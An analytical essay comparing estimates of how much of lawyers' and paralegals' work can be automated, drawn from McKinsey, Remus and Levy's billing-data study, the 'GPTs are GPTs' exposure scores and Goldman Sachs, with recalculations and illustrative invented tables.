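Nussey complained that McKinsey had not shared the scores for individual activities. Outsiders can still apply McKinsey's average rate for each category of activity to a hypothetical lawyer's week to see roughly how the mix of work leads to a figure a little over 20 percent.

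| Category | Share of the week (invented) | McKinsey's automatable share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 5% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Applying expertise | 50% | 18% | 9.0 |
| Dealing with clients and others | 33% | 20% | 6.6 |
| Collecting data | 6% | 64% | 3.8 |
| Processing data | 6% | 69% | 4.1 |
| Total | 100% | | 24.0 |

The two data categories take up 12 percent of this lawyer's week but account for a third of her automatable time. If she moved ten percentage points of her time from applying expertise to processing data, her figure would rise by about five points, to 29 percent. The gap would be much larger between a first-year associate who spends most of the day sorting documents and a partner who spends it with clients.

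The invented week may include too little data work, though. McKinsey Quarterly reported that people earning more than $200,000 a year spent 31 percent of their time collecting and processing data, close to the average for all American workers. Suppose lawyers did the same, with the 31 points split evenly between collecting and processing. If management stayed at 5 percent and the rest of the week were divided between expertise and clients in the same proportion as before, the total would be 33 percent, ten points above McKinsey's figure.

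Either lawyers spend far less time on data than other well-paid people, or the analysts scored lawyers' data activities as harder to automate than average. The second explanation seems more likely, because a lawyer's data consists mostly of prose. A payroll clerk can process a timesheet without interpreting it, but someone checking whether a lease allows subletting has to understand the clause.

The category rates are also averages over activities that McKinsey scored as either fully automatable or not automatable. McKinsey could well have scored all of a lawyer's expert work as not automatable, with the whole 23 percent coming from one or two kinds of paperwork.

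### Why paralegals reached 69 percent

The category rates cannot fully explain the paralegal figure of 69 percent. At those rates, a hypothetical paralegal who spends 50 percent of her week processing data, 35 percent collecting it, 10 percent with clients and 5 percent applying expertise would have a total of 60 percent. Even if she did nothing but process data, she would only just reach 69. Predictable physical work has a higher rate, 81 percent, but filing paper can hardly take up enough of her week to close the gap. The analysts must have judged more of paralegals' data activities automatable than of the average worker's.

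The activities that paralegals share with lawyers normally have the same scores, so the 46-point gap has to come from the activities they don't share and from how each group divides its time. The next table uses invented numbers to show how a single set of scores can produce both of McKinsey's figures.

| Kind of work | Score | Lawyer's time | Paralegal's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing documents and records | 1 | 23% | 45% |
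| Filing, organizing exhibits, keeping the library | 1 | 0% | 24% |
| Legal research and reading records | 0 | 17% | 15% |
| Clients, courts, negotiation, supervision | 0 | 60% | 16% |
| Automatable share | | 23% | 69% |

The figure for lawyers depends partly on how much routine work they can hand to lower-paid staff. If a firm let its paralegals go and had its lawyers prepare the documents themselves, the lawyers' automatable share would go up with no change in the technology. The table does not show that lawyers are better than paralegals at any task.

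### Which activities probably counted

Nussey listed the twelve work activities that McKinsey took from O*NET for lawyers. If lawyers spent the same amount of time on each, every activity would take up a little over 8 percent of their time, and two or three automatable ones would bring the total close to 23 percent. The table below is an inference about which activities those were, based on the capabilities each seems to need and how well McKinsey thought machines could perform them.

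| Work activity | Probably counted as automatable? | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare legal documents | Yes | |
| Prepare documentation of proceedings | Yes | |
| Evaluate information in public or personal records | Unclear | Understanding language |
| Research relevant legal materials | Unclear | Understanding language |
| Identify implications for cases from precedents | No | Reasoning, understanding language |
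| Draft legislation or regulations | No | Reasoning, creativity |
| Interview claimants | No | Understanding language, sensing emotion |
| Meet with people involved in legal processes | No | Understanding language, social skills |
| Provide legal advice to clients | No | Reasoning, social skills |
| Represent clients in legal proceedings | No | Reasoning, social skills |
| Arbitrate disputes | No | Reasoning, social skills |
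| Supervise other legal personnel | No | Social skills |

The best evidence for the first row comes from McKinsey Quarterly's discussion of finance, which gave "prepare sales or other contracts" as an example of collecting and processing data, the kinds of office work that McKinsey considered most automatable. Preparing a will or a lease probably went into the same category. The figure of 69 percent for paralegals also supports this, since they prepare so many documents that it would be hard to reach that figure without counting document preparation as automatable.

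The "no" for interviewing claimants is the most doubtful. McKinsey classified an insurance agent's gathering of customer information as collecting data, so an algorithm working from titles could have classified the interview the same way. But an interviewer has to follow an unscripted story and notice when the claimant is holding something back. Nussey reports that Remus and Levy used interviews as an example of work that would resist automation, because people convey so much without words.

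McKinsey's economy-wide numbers made such skills look less important than they are in a law office. Nussey cited Chui and colleagues' finding that only 4 percent of American work activities needed creativity at the median level, and asked, "Are legal tasks and activities really so different?" His question was reasonable, because six of the twelve activities on his list involve dealing directly with a client, a claimant, a colleague or the parties to a case.

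### Why language understanding decided so much

In its 2015 ratings, McKinsey judged that machines could already write about as well as the median person, at least when generating reports from data, but could not yet read at that level. A document activity could therefore count as automatable if it mostly meant assembling text from known facts, but not if someone first had to work out what another document meant, which lawyers do a great deal.

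Chui and colleagues had estimated that median-level language understanding would add 13 percentage points to the automatable share of American work. McKinsey Quarterly reported that the share would rise from 53 to 60 percent in retailing and from 43 to 66 percent in finance and insurance. The increase in finance was so large because workers there spend about half their time collecting and processing data, and language understanding was evidently the only capability machines lacked for much of that work.

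McKinsey published no equivalent for lawyers. In the invented table of lawyers and paralegals, research and reading records are the activities most likely to switch from 0 to 1. If they did, the lawyer's figure would rise from 23 to 40 percent and the paralegal's from 69 to 84 percent. Advising clients and appearing in court would stay at 0, because they also need reasoning or social skills that machines lacked at the time.

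How much the lawyer's figure rises depends on the level of understanding the analysts required. The 2016 article described median understanding as the ability to recognize "the concepts in everyday communication between people". Reading an indemnity clause takes more than that. If legal research needed top-quartile understanding, a machine with median understanding would leave the figure at 23 percent.

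The part of the estimate about understanding natural language became outdated fastest, and lawyers' work depended on it most. McKinsey's *Don’t ask me, AI just work here*, an explainer about generative AI, put the share of workers' tasks that need a general understanding of natural language at up to 40 percent.

### How the press retold it

Some lawyers were reading McKinsey's work closely before anyone quoted the 23 percent figure. Adam Smith, Esq. (2015), a website about the business of law firms, discussed McKinsey's first interim findings in November 2015. Its commentator called "Will lawyers' jobs disappear?" the wrong question and urged firms to look at specific activities, the cost of automating them, and whether clients would see the result as better or worse service.

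The number reached a wide audience in March 2017, when Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times McKinsey's estimate that "23 percent of a lawyer's job can be automated". He used it to reassure his readers. In the passage that Hot Air's *Sorry, a robot is not about to replace your lawyer* (2017) reprinted, he cited Remus and Levy's estimate that new legal technology would cut lawyers' hours by 13 percent, then presented McKinsey's work as broader research with a similarly gradual outlook. He cited the January report for the finding that technology could automate nearly half of all tasks, but he named only McKinsey when he wrote about lawyers, so he may have taken the 23 percent from the chart.

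Lohr's wording was fairly accurate. He explained that McKinsey counted technology that was "widely available or at least being tested in a lab", which matches the definition of demonstrated technology. But he left out the word "adapting", so a reader could easily think that a firm could buy software that did 23 percent of a lawyer's job, when in some cases nobody had built it. The CNBC article that beSpacific's *Experts say 23% of lawyers’ work can be automated* quoted was less accurate, since it referred only to "existing technology".

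William Vogeler's article for the legal website FindLaw, *Automation Replaces About 23 Percent of Lawyer's Work*, gave the figure as "only 23 percent of a lawyer's tasks". McKinsey measured time, and a share of tasks can differ a lot from a share of time. For example, if only the first two of the twelve activities on Nussey's list can be automated, they make up 17 percent of a lawyer's activities, but they could take up 5 percent of one lawyer's year and 50 percent of another's. The headline also uses the present tense, as if the automation had already happened.

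Vogeler then claimed that McKinsey expected it to be "a decade before artificial intelligence will take over any lawyer jobs". The most likely source is McKinsey Quarterly's statement that "automation will eliminate very few occupations entirely in the next decade", since Vogeler quotes another sentence that appears in the same article. But that statement concerns whole occupations, and the occupation of lawyer would still exist even if many lawyers lost their jobs. Another possible source is Lohr's report that legal experts expected technology to split up legal work over a decade or two, but that was a guess about pace, and Lohr did not attribute it to McKinsey.

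Other writers connected the figure to job losses. An Axios story about the threat to legal jobs presented the 13 percent cut in billed hours as the reason to worry and the 23 percent as the "glass half-full", presumably because it left lawyers with 77 percent of their work. IT Chronicles' *Your Court-Appointed Chatbot* reported that automation could "replace" a similar share of a lawyer's job. About a year after the McKinsey report, FindLaw wrote that the future the report had described was "already here", but acknowledged that the country's 1.1 million legal professionals had not lost their jobs in 2017.

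Frank Levy had objected to this reasoning in Lohr's article. Practice Source's *A.I. Is Doing Legal Work. But It Won't Replace Lawyers, Yet* reprinted his comment, which rejected as untrue the popular view that once a machine can do one piece of the work, "the rest of the job is toast". Spread evenly over a 50-hour week, 23 percent is eleven and a half hours, and McKinsey's figure doesn't show what a firm would do with them. McKinsey has repeated this point, including in *Agents, robots, and us*, which gives a newer estimate that technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57 percent of US work hours.

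### The later 22 and 35 percent

A slightly different pair of numbers began to circulate after McKinsey published another report on automation at the end of 2017. MIT Technology Review wrote that McKinsey estimated 22 percent of a lawyer's job and 35 percent of a law clerk's could be automated, in a passage quoted in Practice Source's *Lawyer-Bots Are Shaking Up Jobs*. The passage does not name a McKinsey report and refers readers to another Technology Review article.

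IT Chronicles attributed the same numbers to a McKinsey study from December 2017. That attribution is weak, because the IT Chronicles paragraph also credits the study with the finding that 60 percent of occupations have at least 30 percent automatable activities, which McKinsey had been publishing since 2015. The writer may have combined several McKinsey reports. The primary source of the 22 and 35 percent remains untraced, so the 23 percent from the chart is the better-supported McKinsey figure for lawyers from this period.

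The difference between 22 and 23 percent amounts to half an hour in a 50-hour week, and an update to O*NET's data or a change to one time weight could produce it. If the figure for law clerks refers to those who research and draft for judges, McKinsey put them much closer to lawyers than to paralegals, whereas Frey and Osborne had labeled both clerks and paralegals as fully automatable. Researching and drafting opinions require the kind of reading that McKinsey thought machines could not yet do.

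Lawyers who read the December report mostly found it reassuring. *BigLaw Is Behind The Automation Curve* (Moradzadeh, 2017) placed lawyers and accountants among the professions that McKinsey saw as "relatively safe from automation". Such judgments can be coarse. An online McKinsey exhibit on the future of work, for example, puts lawyers and judges in a single group, "Professionals", with engineers, scientists, academics and legal support staff. If the support staff include paralegals, the group combines two occupations with very different figures in McKinsey's own chart, 23 percent for lawyers and 69 percent for paralegals.

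## A rival estimate from law firms' bills

McKinsey's analysts had to infer how lawyers divide their time. Large companies have better records because their law firms' invoices break each lawyer's work into small blocks of time. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) based their 13 percent estimate on such invoices.

Remus and Levy were responding to claims like the 2011 New York Times headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Scholars had later said that document-sorting software was pushing junior lawyers out of work, without checking how much of their time junior lawyers had spent sorting documents. To judge what the software could do, Remus and Levy interviewed computer scientists, developers and practicing lawyers over eighteen months.

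beSpacific dates their first draft to December 30, 2015. The time tables that Legal IT Insider's *Can Robots be Lawyers?* copied from the draft match the published ones. The article gained some newer examples of software before it came out in 2017, but the estimate itself dates from 2015.

### What an invoice records

The invoices, dated 2012 to early 2015, came from Sky Analytics, a consulting firm that analyzes legal bills for corporate clients. Those from 2014 totaled $2.31 billion. Each entry carried a code from the Uniform Task-Based Management System, the standard list of billing codes for legal work. According to Boutot (2005), the American Bar Association's litigation section developed the system in the mid-1990s with corporate counsel, large companies and law firms, so that clients could see what each part of a case cost.

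Remus and Levy merged the system's 114 codes into 13 kinds of work. Some of the codes are very broad. UTBMS (2023) puts thinking, planning, discussions, writing and meetings about a case under a single code, L120. Code L110, fact investigation, includes both interviewing witnesses and reading documents to learn the facts. Software might help a good deal with the reading and very little with the interviews, but the invoice doesn't separate them.

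Lawyers also have some choice in how they label their hours. Thomson Reuters' *About task and activity codes* gives the example of a lawyer who spends 0.6 hours on research for a summary judgment motion. Her task code would be L240, for dispositive motions. Only an optional activity code, A102, would identify the work as research, and few clients ask for activity codes. The research director of a large firm also told Remus and Levy that clients dislike seeing a lot of research on a bill, so partners may move those hours to another heading or leave them off.

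This probably explains why legal research accounts for only 0.5 percent of hours in the next table. The last column shows how much of lawyers' time Remus and Levy expected software to save on each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Hours, smaller firms | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 3.6% | 85% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | 19% |
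| Document drafting | 5.0% | 4.0% | 19% |
| Case administration and management | 3.7% | 5.6% | 19% |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 9.6% | 5% |
| Other communications | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
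| Negotiation | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Document management | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5% |

"Document drafting" here means contracts, wills and deeds, while "legal writing" means briefs and memos. Document review, the work in the Times headline, took up about 4 percent of hours at the largest firms. Its share was only 6 percent even in the 2012 invoices, from the year a federal judge first approved the use of software for this work. Clients had been pressing firms for a decade to send document review offshore or to cheaper contract lawyers, so much of it had probably left the firms before the software arrived.

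### Why document review looked easy

Remus and Levy asked whether a programmer could model a lawyer's thinking as a set of instructions, either by writing out the rules or by training a statistical model on examples. Training works only if the examples share a consistent pattern.

Document review in discovery has such a pattern. The lawyer answers the same question about every document, namely whether it responds to the other side's request, and there may be a million documents. With the software, known as predictive coding, lawyers who know the case first read a sample of one or two thousand and mark each as responsive or not. The program then estimates an equation of the form

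Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

where Y is 1 for a responsive document and 0 for any other. Each X is a feature of the document, such as how often a keyword or a three-word phrase occurs in it, each β is the weight that the program learns for that feature, and ε is the error. The program applies the weights to the unread documents and gives each a probability of being responsive. In a later version, the lawyers check the highest-ranked documents, the program learns from their corrections, and they repeat this until the top of the list no longer looks responsive.

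Earlier programs searched for keywords, so they missed documents that expressed the same idea in other words. Remus and Levy describe latent semantic analysis, which reduces this problem by counting which words occur together. If "automobile" and "vehicle" both tend to appear in documents with "safety", "braking" and "distance", the program treats them as close in meaning.

In studies that Remus and Levy cite, many of these programs found a larger share of the responsive documents than human reviewers did (higher recall), and a larger share of the documents they picked were responsive (higher precision). Lawyers still had to mark the sample, choose a product, defend the choice in court if necessary, and read the documents with middling probabilities. For small cases, this preparation wasn't worth the trouble. Remus and Levy nevertheless assumed that the programs would save 85 percent of hours,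 because they did not want to underestimate the effect.

Due diligence, the checking lawyers do before a merger or other deal, also involves reading many documents, but Remus and Levy put it in the 19 percent group. Software could find every assignment clause in a set of contracts. However, it could not reliably notice a contract with a party the client is legally barred from dealing with unless its training examples had included something similar. Lawyers do due diligence partly to find problems that nobody expected.

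They judged legal research the same way. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used IBM's Watson, had a program that answered bankruptcy questions typed in plain English. Experts first had to break the source documents into passages and attach practice questions to each. The program then searched them, often better than the older databases, but a lawyer still had to decide what to search for and whether a case with slightly different facts would help the client.

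### Why arguing and talking looked hard

Remus and Levy disagreed with commentators who saw the Associated Press's automated baseball reports as a sign that automated briefs were close. A baseball game has fixed rules, a pitch-by-pitch record and a final score, so a program can pick prewritten phrases and insert the players' names. The writer of a brief has to decide which law applies to the facts and which facts matter under that law. Opposing lawyers may cite the same case, and each has to show why it supports her side. Remus and Levy considered it "currently impossible" to model this use of precedent for a computer.

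The other obstacle they saw was unstructured conversation, which is part of client advice, witness interviews, negotiation and court work. A lawyer may spend hours with a criminal defendant before he trusts her enough to tell the whole story. To respond well, she has to understand his words and know who he is and what he wants. Researchers had programs that could detect when a user was frustrated, but Remus and Levy thought this was far from recognizing the mixed emotions that people sense in each other without being able to name them.

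Remus and Levy's weakest judgment is placing legal analysis and strategy, the largest category of hours, in the 19 percent group. They give two reasons. Companies such as Lex Machina sold software that predicted judges' rulings, often more accurately than lawyers did, and "expert systems" could lead a user through a narrow legal problem with a series of questions. One of these, DoNotPay, had helped drivers overturn at least 160,000 parking tickets. But Remus and Levy also note that many users of expert systems would never have hired a lawyer and that prediction software's effect on employment is ambiguous, so neither reason gives much support for a 19 percent saving.

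### The calculation and where its percentages came from

For the largest firms the sum is

0.85 × 4.1 + 0.19 × 39.0 + 0.05 × 56.0 = 3.5 + 7.4 + 2.8 = 13.7

Remus and Levy report this as 13 percent. The five kinds of work in the middle group add up to 39.7 percent of hours, which matches one of their tables, but another table lists 39.0. The error changes the total by about a tenth of a point. The same calculation for the smaller firms gives 13.5 percent.

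Document review contributes 3.5 points to the result. Legal analysis and strategy contributes 5.4, more than any other category, although the argument behind it is the weakest.

Because law firms are slow to adopt technology, Remus and Levy spread the 13 percent loss of hours over five years rather than one, which gives about 2.5 percent a year. They pointed out that this would still be fast, since output per hour in American business as a whole had grown by slightly less than 1.5 percent a year over the previous decade.

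The 85 percent figure was their own assumption. The 19 and 5 percent figures come from studies of other occupations, because nobody had measured how much time software saved lawyers.

The 19 percent comes from a large bank. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), which Levy wrote with David Autor and Richard Murnane, calls it Cabot Bank and describes its department for problem checks, such as overdrafts and stopped payments. Clerks spent much of the day looking for paper checks in boxes. The bank first reorganized the work so that one clerk dealt with all the problems on an account, and then replaced the paper with digital images. The number of staff fell 28 percent, from 650 to 470, while the volume stayed at 65,000 checks a day.

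Remus and Levy attributed two thirds of that drop to the digital images, which gives a saving of 19 percent, and called this division "computer-friendly". In the original article, however, the reorganization alone cut the department from 650 people to 530, and the images cut it from 530 to 470, so the images accounted for only one third of the drop. That would make the saving about 9 percent and lower the estimate for lawyers from 13.7 to 9.9 percent.

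One argument for the higher figure is that the bank's managers designed the reorganization with the images in mind and might not have reorganized otherwise. Remus and Levy do not make this argument. They may have wanted, as with document review, to avoid understating the effect of computers.

The 5 percent figure comes from a study of 42 medical practices over three years. Doctors' output per day rose by about 5 percent when their practice's use of electronic records increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary. This gain from fuller use of a record-keeping system has no obvious connection with how much time software could save a lawyer writing a brief or preparing for trial. Remus and Levy offer the figure only as a rough guide to what a limited innovation can do. They call the exercise "imprecise at best" and accept that some readers may not find it helpful.

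### Junior lawyers and partners

Many people expected software to take work from junior lawyers first, because they do the simplest work. Remus and Levy tested this by comparing how lawyers at different career stages spend their time at the largest firms. They reasoned that a profit-seeking firm gives each task to the cheapest lawyer who can do it well enough, so juniors do the work that people find easy. If that work were also easy for software, juniors' hours would be concentrated in the automatable categories.

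| Share of hours | Associates, up to 2 years | Associates, over 2 years | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 23.5% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Fact investigation | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Other communications | 9.0% | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| Advising clients | 8.3% | 6.2% | 14.8% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 12.0% | 14.7% | 13.8% |

Remus and Levy concluded that there was no strong relationship between a lawyer's rank and how easily a machine could do the work. Juniors spend a larger share of their hours on document review than senior lawyers do, as expected, but they also spend twice as large a share as partners on fact investigation, which Remus and Levy considered hard to automate. Interviewing a witness takes less experience than advising a chief executive, yet both depend on conversation.

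That conclusion holds for the categories, but their percentages still produce a modest difference between the groups. Applying the same three savings to each group's hours gives 16.7 percent for the newest associates, 14.0 for the more experienced ones and 12.1 for partners. Document review accounts for the whole gap, and without it the newest associates would save 9.4 percent of their hours and partners 11.2, since partners spend more time on strategy.

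### Who is missing from the bills

Remus and Levy acknowledge gaps in their data. It leaves out solo practitioners, who are about 40 percent of American lawyers, and contract lawyers, who by then did much of the document review. It also leaves out work that firms never bill, such as finding new clients. Every invoice went to a corporate client. Sky Analytics' customers changed from year to year, so the data can't show a trend.

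The estimate is probably too low for the profession as a whole because it leaves out solo practitioners. Many of them prepare simple wills or incorporation papers for small businesses, which companies such as LegalZoom were already selling online. Levy told the reporter Pat Murphy in October 2017 that he expected solo practitioners to keep losing this kind of work. He thought litigation was safer because templates are of little use once there is an opponent.

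Contract lawyers could also raise the figure, since their work is the most automatable. Industry professionals told Remus and Levy that the growing volume of discovery documents had so far kept contract lawyers' employment steady.

Public defenders' records could fill part of this gap. The State of Maine's *Litigation Code Set for PDS defenderData*, a list for public defenders, has codes like those on corporate bills, plus extra codes for paralegals and travel. A researcher would have to match the lists carefully, because code L600 means paralegal work in Maine's list but the identification of electronic evidence in EDRM's *UTBMS eDiscovery Code Set*.

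The calculation also assumes that the amount and quality of legal work stay constant, so every hour saved reduces lawyers' work by an hour. Remus and Levy had some evidence for this assumption in the short run, since billed hours at large firms had barely grown since 2010. They did not expect it to hold in the long run, and noted that by many estimates more than three quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet.

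### Changing one assumption at a time

Remus and Levy published their hours and percentages, so anyone can redo the calculation. Each row below changes one of their assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Hours saved at the largest firms |
|---|---|
| As published | 13.7% |
| Software saves all document review time | 14.3% |
| Legal analysis and strategy moves to the 5 percent group | 9.7% |
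| The bank's images explain one third of its staff cut | 9.9% |
| Software saves half of the time spent on legal writing and document drafting | 20.4% |
| The whole 5 percent group moves to 19 percent | 21.5% |

Perfect document review software would add less than a percentage point, because so few hours are left to save. Most of the uncertainty is in the other two groups, which together account for 95 percent of lawyers' hours.

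The last row shows the total if software affected briefs, advice and court work only as much as Remus and Levy thought it already affected due diligence. The total rises by more than half. There is reason to assume that much for legal writing, because language models now produce the kind of argumentative prose that Remus and Levy thought no program could write, but there is still little reason to assume it for court appearances. Changing only the two writing categories, as in the row above, gives almost the same total.

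They acknowledged this weakness, calling their analysis "admittedly linear", meaning that it extended current trends and could miss a radical change. They said that anyone who predicted such a change ought to explain how it would come about, which was a fair demand in 2015. Two years later, Levy told Murphy that better ways of representing language would let computers do work that they had so far been unable to do.

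### The same hours at McKinsey's rates

The two estimates differ by ten percentage points, which might be because Remus and Levy measured hours at one kind of firm, while McKinsey inferred hours for the whole occupation. One way to check is to apply McKinsey's average rates for each activity category to the billed hours. This requires sorting the 13 kinds of billed work into McKinsey's categories, and some of the choices are debatable.

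| McKinsey's category | Kinds of work from the bills | Share of hours | McKinsey's automatable share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | Case administration | 3.7% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Applying expertise | Analysis and strategy, legal writing | 39.9% | 18% | 7.2 |
| Dealing with clients and others | Advice, communications, court, negotiation, fact investigation | 44.2% | 20% | 8.8 |
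| Collecting data | Research, due diligence | 2.5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Processing data | Document review, drafting, document management | 9.5% | 69% | 6.6 |
| Total | | 99.8% | | 24.5 |

The total is close to McKinsey's 23 percent for lawyers. If fact investigation counted as collecting data, the total would be 28.6 percent. So the hours on the bills are roughly compatible with McKinsey's figure, and most of the gap between 13 and 23 percent comes from how the researchers scored the work.

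Remus and Levy considered only software already on sale or nearly so, and they allowed for partial savings, whereas McKinsey scored each activity as all or nothing. If they had counted only work that software could mostly take over, their total would have been 4.1 percent, all of it from document review. The other ten percentage points come from small savings on work that lawyers would still do themselves.

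For a large corporate firm, the bills show how lawyers spend their working week better than anything in O*NET does. McKinsey's 23 percent estimate has the advantage of also covering solo practitioners, but McKinsey's analysts inferred those lawyers' hours too.

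## Exposure scores for language models since 2023

In 2017 McKinsey's analysts thought machines could not yet read as well as an ordinary person, and Remus and Levy thought no program could write a brief. Both judgments looked dated soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But language models also made mistakes, so it became hard to say simply whether a machine could do a task. A model might draft a usable lease in a minute, but a lawyer would still have to check it, so researchers began to ask how much time the lawyer would save.

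*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) framed this question in the way most later researchers have. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells the models they were assessing. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. *Science* published a version in 2024.

### The rubric

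Eloundou and colleagues called a task exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task could be exposed whether the model took it over or only assisted. They admitted that the threshold of one half was somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because raters could apply it easily and because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates.

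Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best model. The model could accept about 2,000 words of input and had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it. Raters gave each task one of three labels, which Eloundou and colleagues added up in three ways.

| Label | Meaning | Points in α | Points in β | Points in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
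| E1 | The model alone, in a chat window, can halve it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone cannot, but software built on it could | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Raters used a separate label, E3, for tasks that needed image capabilities, but the analysis merged it with E2. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' points, and most of the analysis gave double weight to the tasks that O\*NET calls "core". Eloundou and colleagues treated α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and usually reported β. None of these three measures uses working hours.

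The E2 label depends a good deal on the rater's imagination, since it applies whenever "it is easy to imagine" software that would halve the time a task takes. The rubric's examples include a program that summarizes all previous cases in an area of law and writes research memos for a firm. Raters could easily imagine such a program in 2023, when a firm would have had trouble buying a reliable one.

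### Scoring two of a lawyer's tasks

O\*NET's task list for lawyers includes drafting wills, leases and contracts. The rubric's examples of direct exposure (E1) include writing text according to complex instructions, and a short will fits within the 2,000-word limit. A rater would choose E1 if they thought a lawyer using the model could turn the client's instructions into a checked will in half the usual time. A sixty-page commercial lease exceeds the limit and would get E2, because under the rubric longer documents need additional software. The O\*NET task covers both documents, so the rater has to decide which is typical.

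The rubric labels negotiating contracts E2 in a worked example, because each side could write down its position and a model could settle the differences. Many people would first have to agree to work that way. But the rubric also assigns E0 to any task that requires a high degree of human interaction, so a rater who pictures two lawyers arguing across a table could reasonably choose E0. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and the model tended to have trouble rating negotiations and meetings.

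If drafting is rated E1 and negotiating E2, a lawyer who did only those two tasks would score 50 percent by α, 75 percent by β and 100 percent by ζ. The 100 percent score means that software might let her do each task in half the time, not that a model could replace her.

### Human raters and GPT-4

The human raters were the researchers and people OpenAI already employed to review its models' answers. They scored O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and a subset of the tasks, mostly without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 tasks and was given the occupation for each. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations, and that good labels would need people who do the work.

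The next table compares the two sets of labels. The last column, calculated from the two averages, shows how often the raters would have agreed if both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions.

| Measure | Average task score, humans | Average task score, GPT-4 | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 75% |
| β | 0.31 | 0.35 | 65.6% | 39% |
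| ζ | 0.47 | 0.56 | 82.1% | 50% |

The 80.8 percent agreement on α means little, because the humans and GPT-4 each rejected about 85 percent of tasks and would have agreed on most of those by chance. The correlation between their α labels was only 0.22, against 0.65 for ζ. They mostly agreed on whether language models would ever matter for a task, but hardly at all on which tasks a model could already speed up by itself, which would have mattered more to a law firm deciding what to buy in 2023.

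The scores also depended on the prompt. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded the rubric they gave GPT-4, the model's new β labels matched its old ones 76 percent of the time.

### The headline shares and the scores for legal jobs

The best-known result, which uses β, is that about 80 percent of American workers are in occupations where at least 10 percent of the tasks are exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone. With additional software the share could reach 49 percent, but nearly all of that increase depends on programs that did not yet exist.

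*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) still uses Eloundou and colleagues' results to classify jobs, and it includes a table of scores for individual occupations. Lawyers score 0.432, judges 0.405 and law teachers 0.457. Lawyers have 22 tasks in this table, so their score equals 9.5 points out of 22, which is consistent with β because that measure allows half points.

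Many combinations of labels add up to 9.5. If nine tasks are E1 and one is E2, 45 percent of the tasks have some exposure. If no task is E1 and nineteen are E2, 86 percent do. A score of 0.432 is therefore consistent with a chatbot already helping a lawyer with anywhere from none to nine of her tasks.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives paralegals a score of 0.53 on GPT-4's labels. The gap between lawyers and paralegals is therefore much smaller than in McKinsey's estimates, which were 23 percent for lawyers and 69 percent for paralegals. A measure of speed gives credit for partial help, and lawyers do a lot of reading and writing that a model can help with. GPT-4 also labeled every legal secretary task E1 or E2, as it did for all the tasks of 85 other occupations. Human raters did so for only 15 occupations.

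### Goldman Sachs and the 44 percent

In March 2023 Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of the work in legal occupations. Only administrative support, at 46 percent, scored higher. The average across the American economy was 25 percent.

The economists did not score individual tasks. They started with O\*NET's broadest descriptions of work, of which they counted 39, and judged from earlier research that generative AI could perform 13 of them:

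- getting information, processing it, analyzing it, documenting it, and interpreting it for others
- monitoring processes, identifying objects and events, and estimating quantities
- checking compliance with standards, and updating and using knowledge
- scheduling, planning and prioritizing, and administrative work

Everything else counted as zero, including negotiating and advising.

O\*NET also rates how demanding each activity is in a given occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could handle work up to level 4, using O\*NET's examples as a guide. For getting information, level 2 is following a standard blueprint, level 4 is reviewing a budget, and level 6 is studying international tax laws. The scale does not always suit legal work. Under this assumption, AI could not study foreign tax law, but it could work out how foreign tax laws apply to American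 exports, because that counts as interpreting information at level 4.

To get a percentage for each occupation, they averaged its essential activities, giving more weight to the important and complex ones. They excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labor, and combined the occupations using employment figures. They published no formula for the average, so it is unclear how they treated activities rated above 4. In *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, his personal notes on the report, Andy Matuschak assumes they excluded such activities entirely. For example, O\*NET rates information gathering by market research analysts at 5.35. On his reading none of it counts as automatable, although much of it is surely simpler than that, so the estimate would be too low.

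Lowering the cut-off for AI's ability to level 2 reduces the American total from 25 to 14 percent. Raising it to level 6 increases the total only to 27 percent, presumably because most occupations need the 13 activities at level 4 or below, and the other activities count as zero however capable the AI is.

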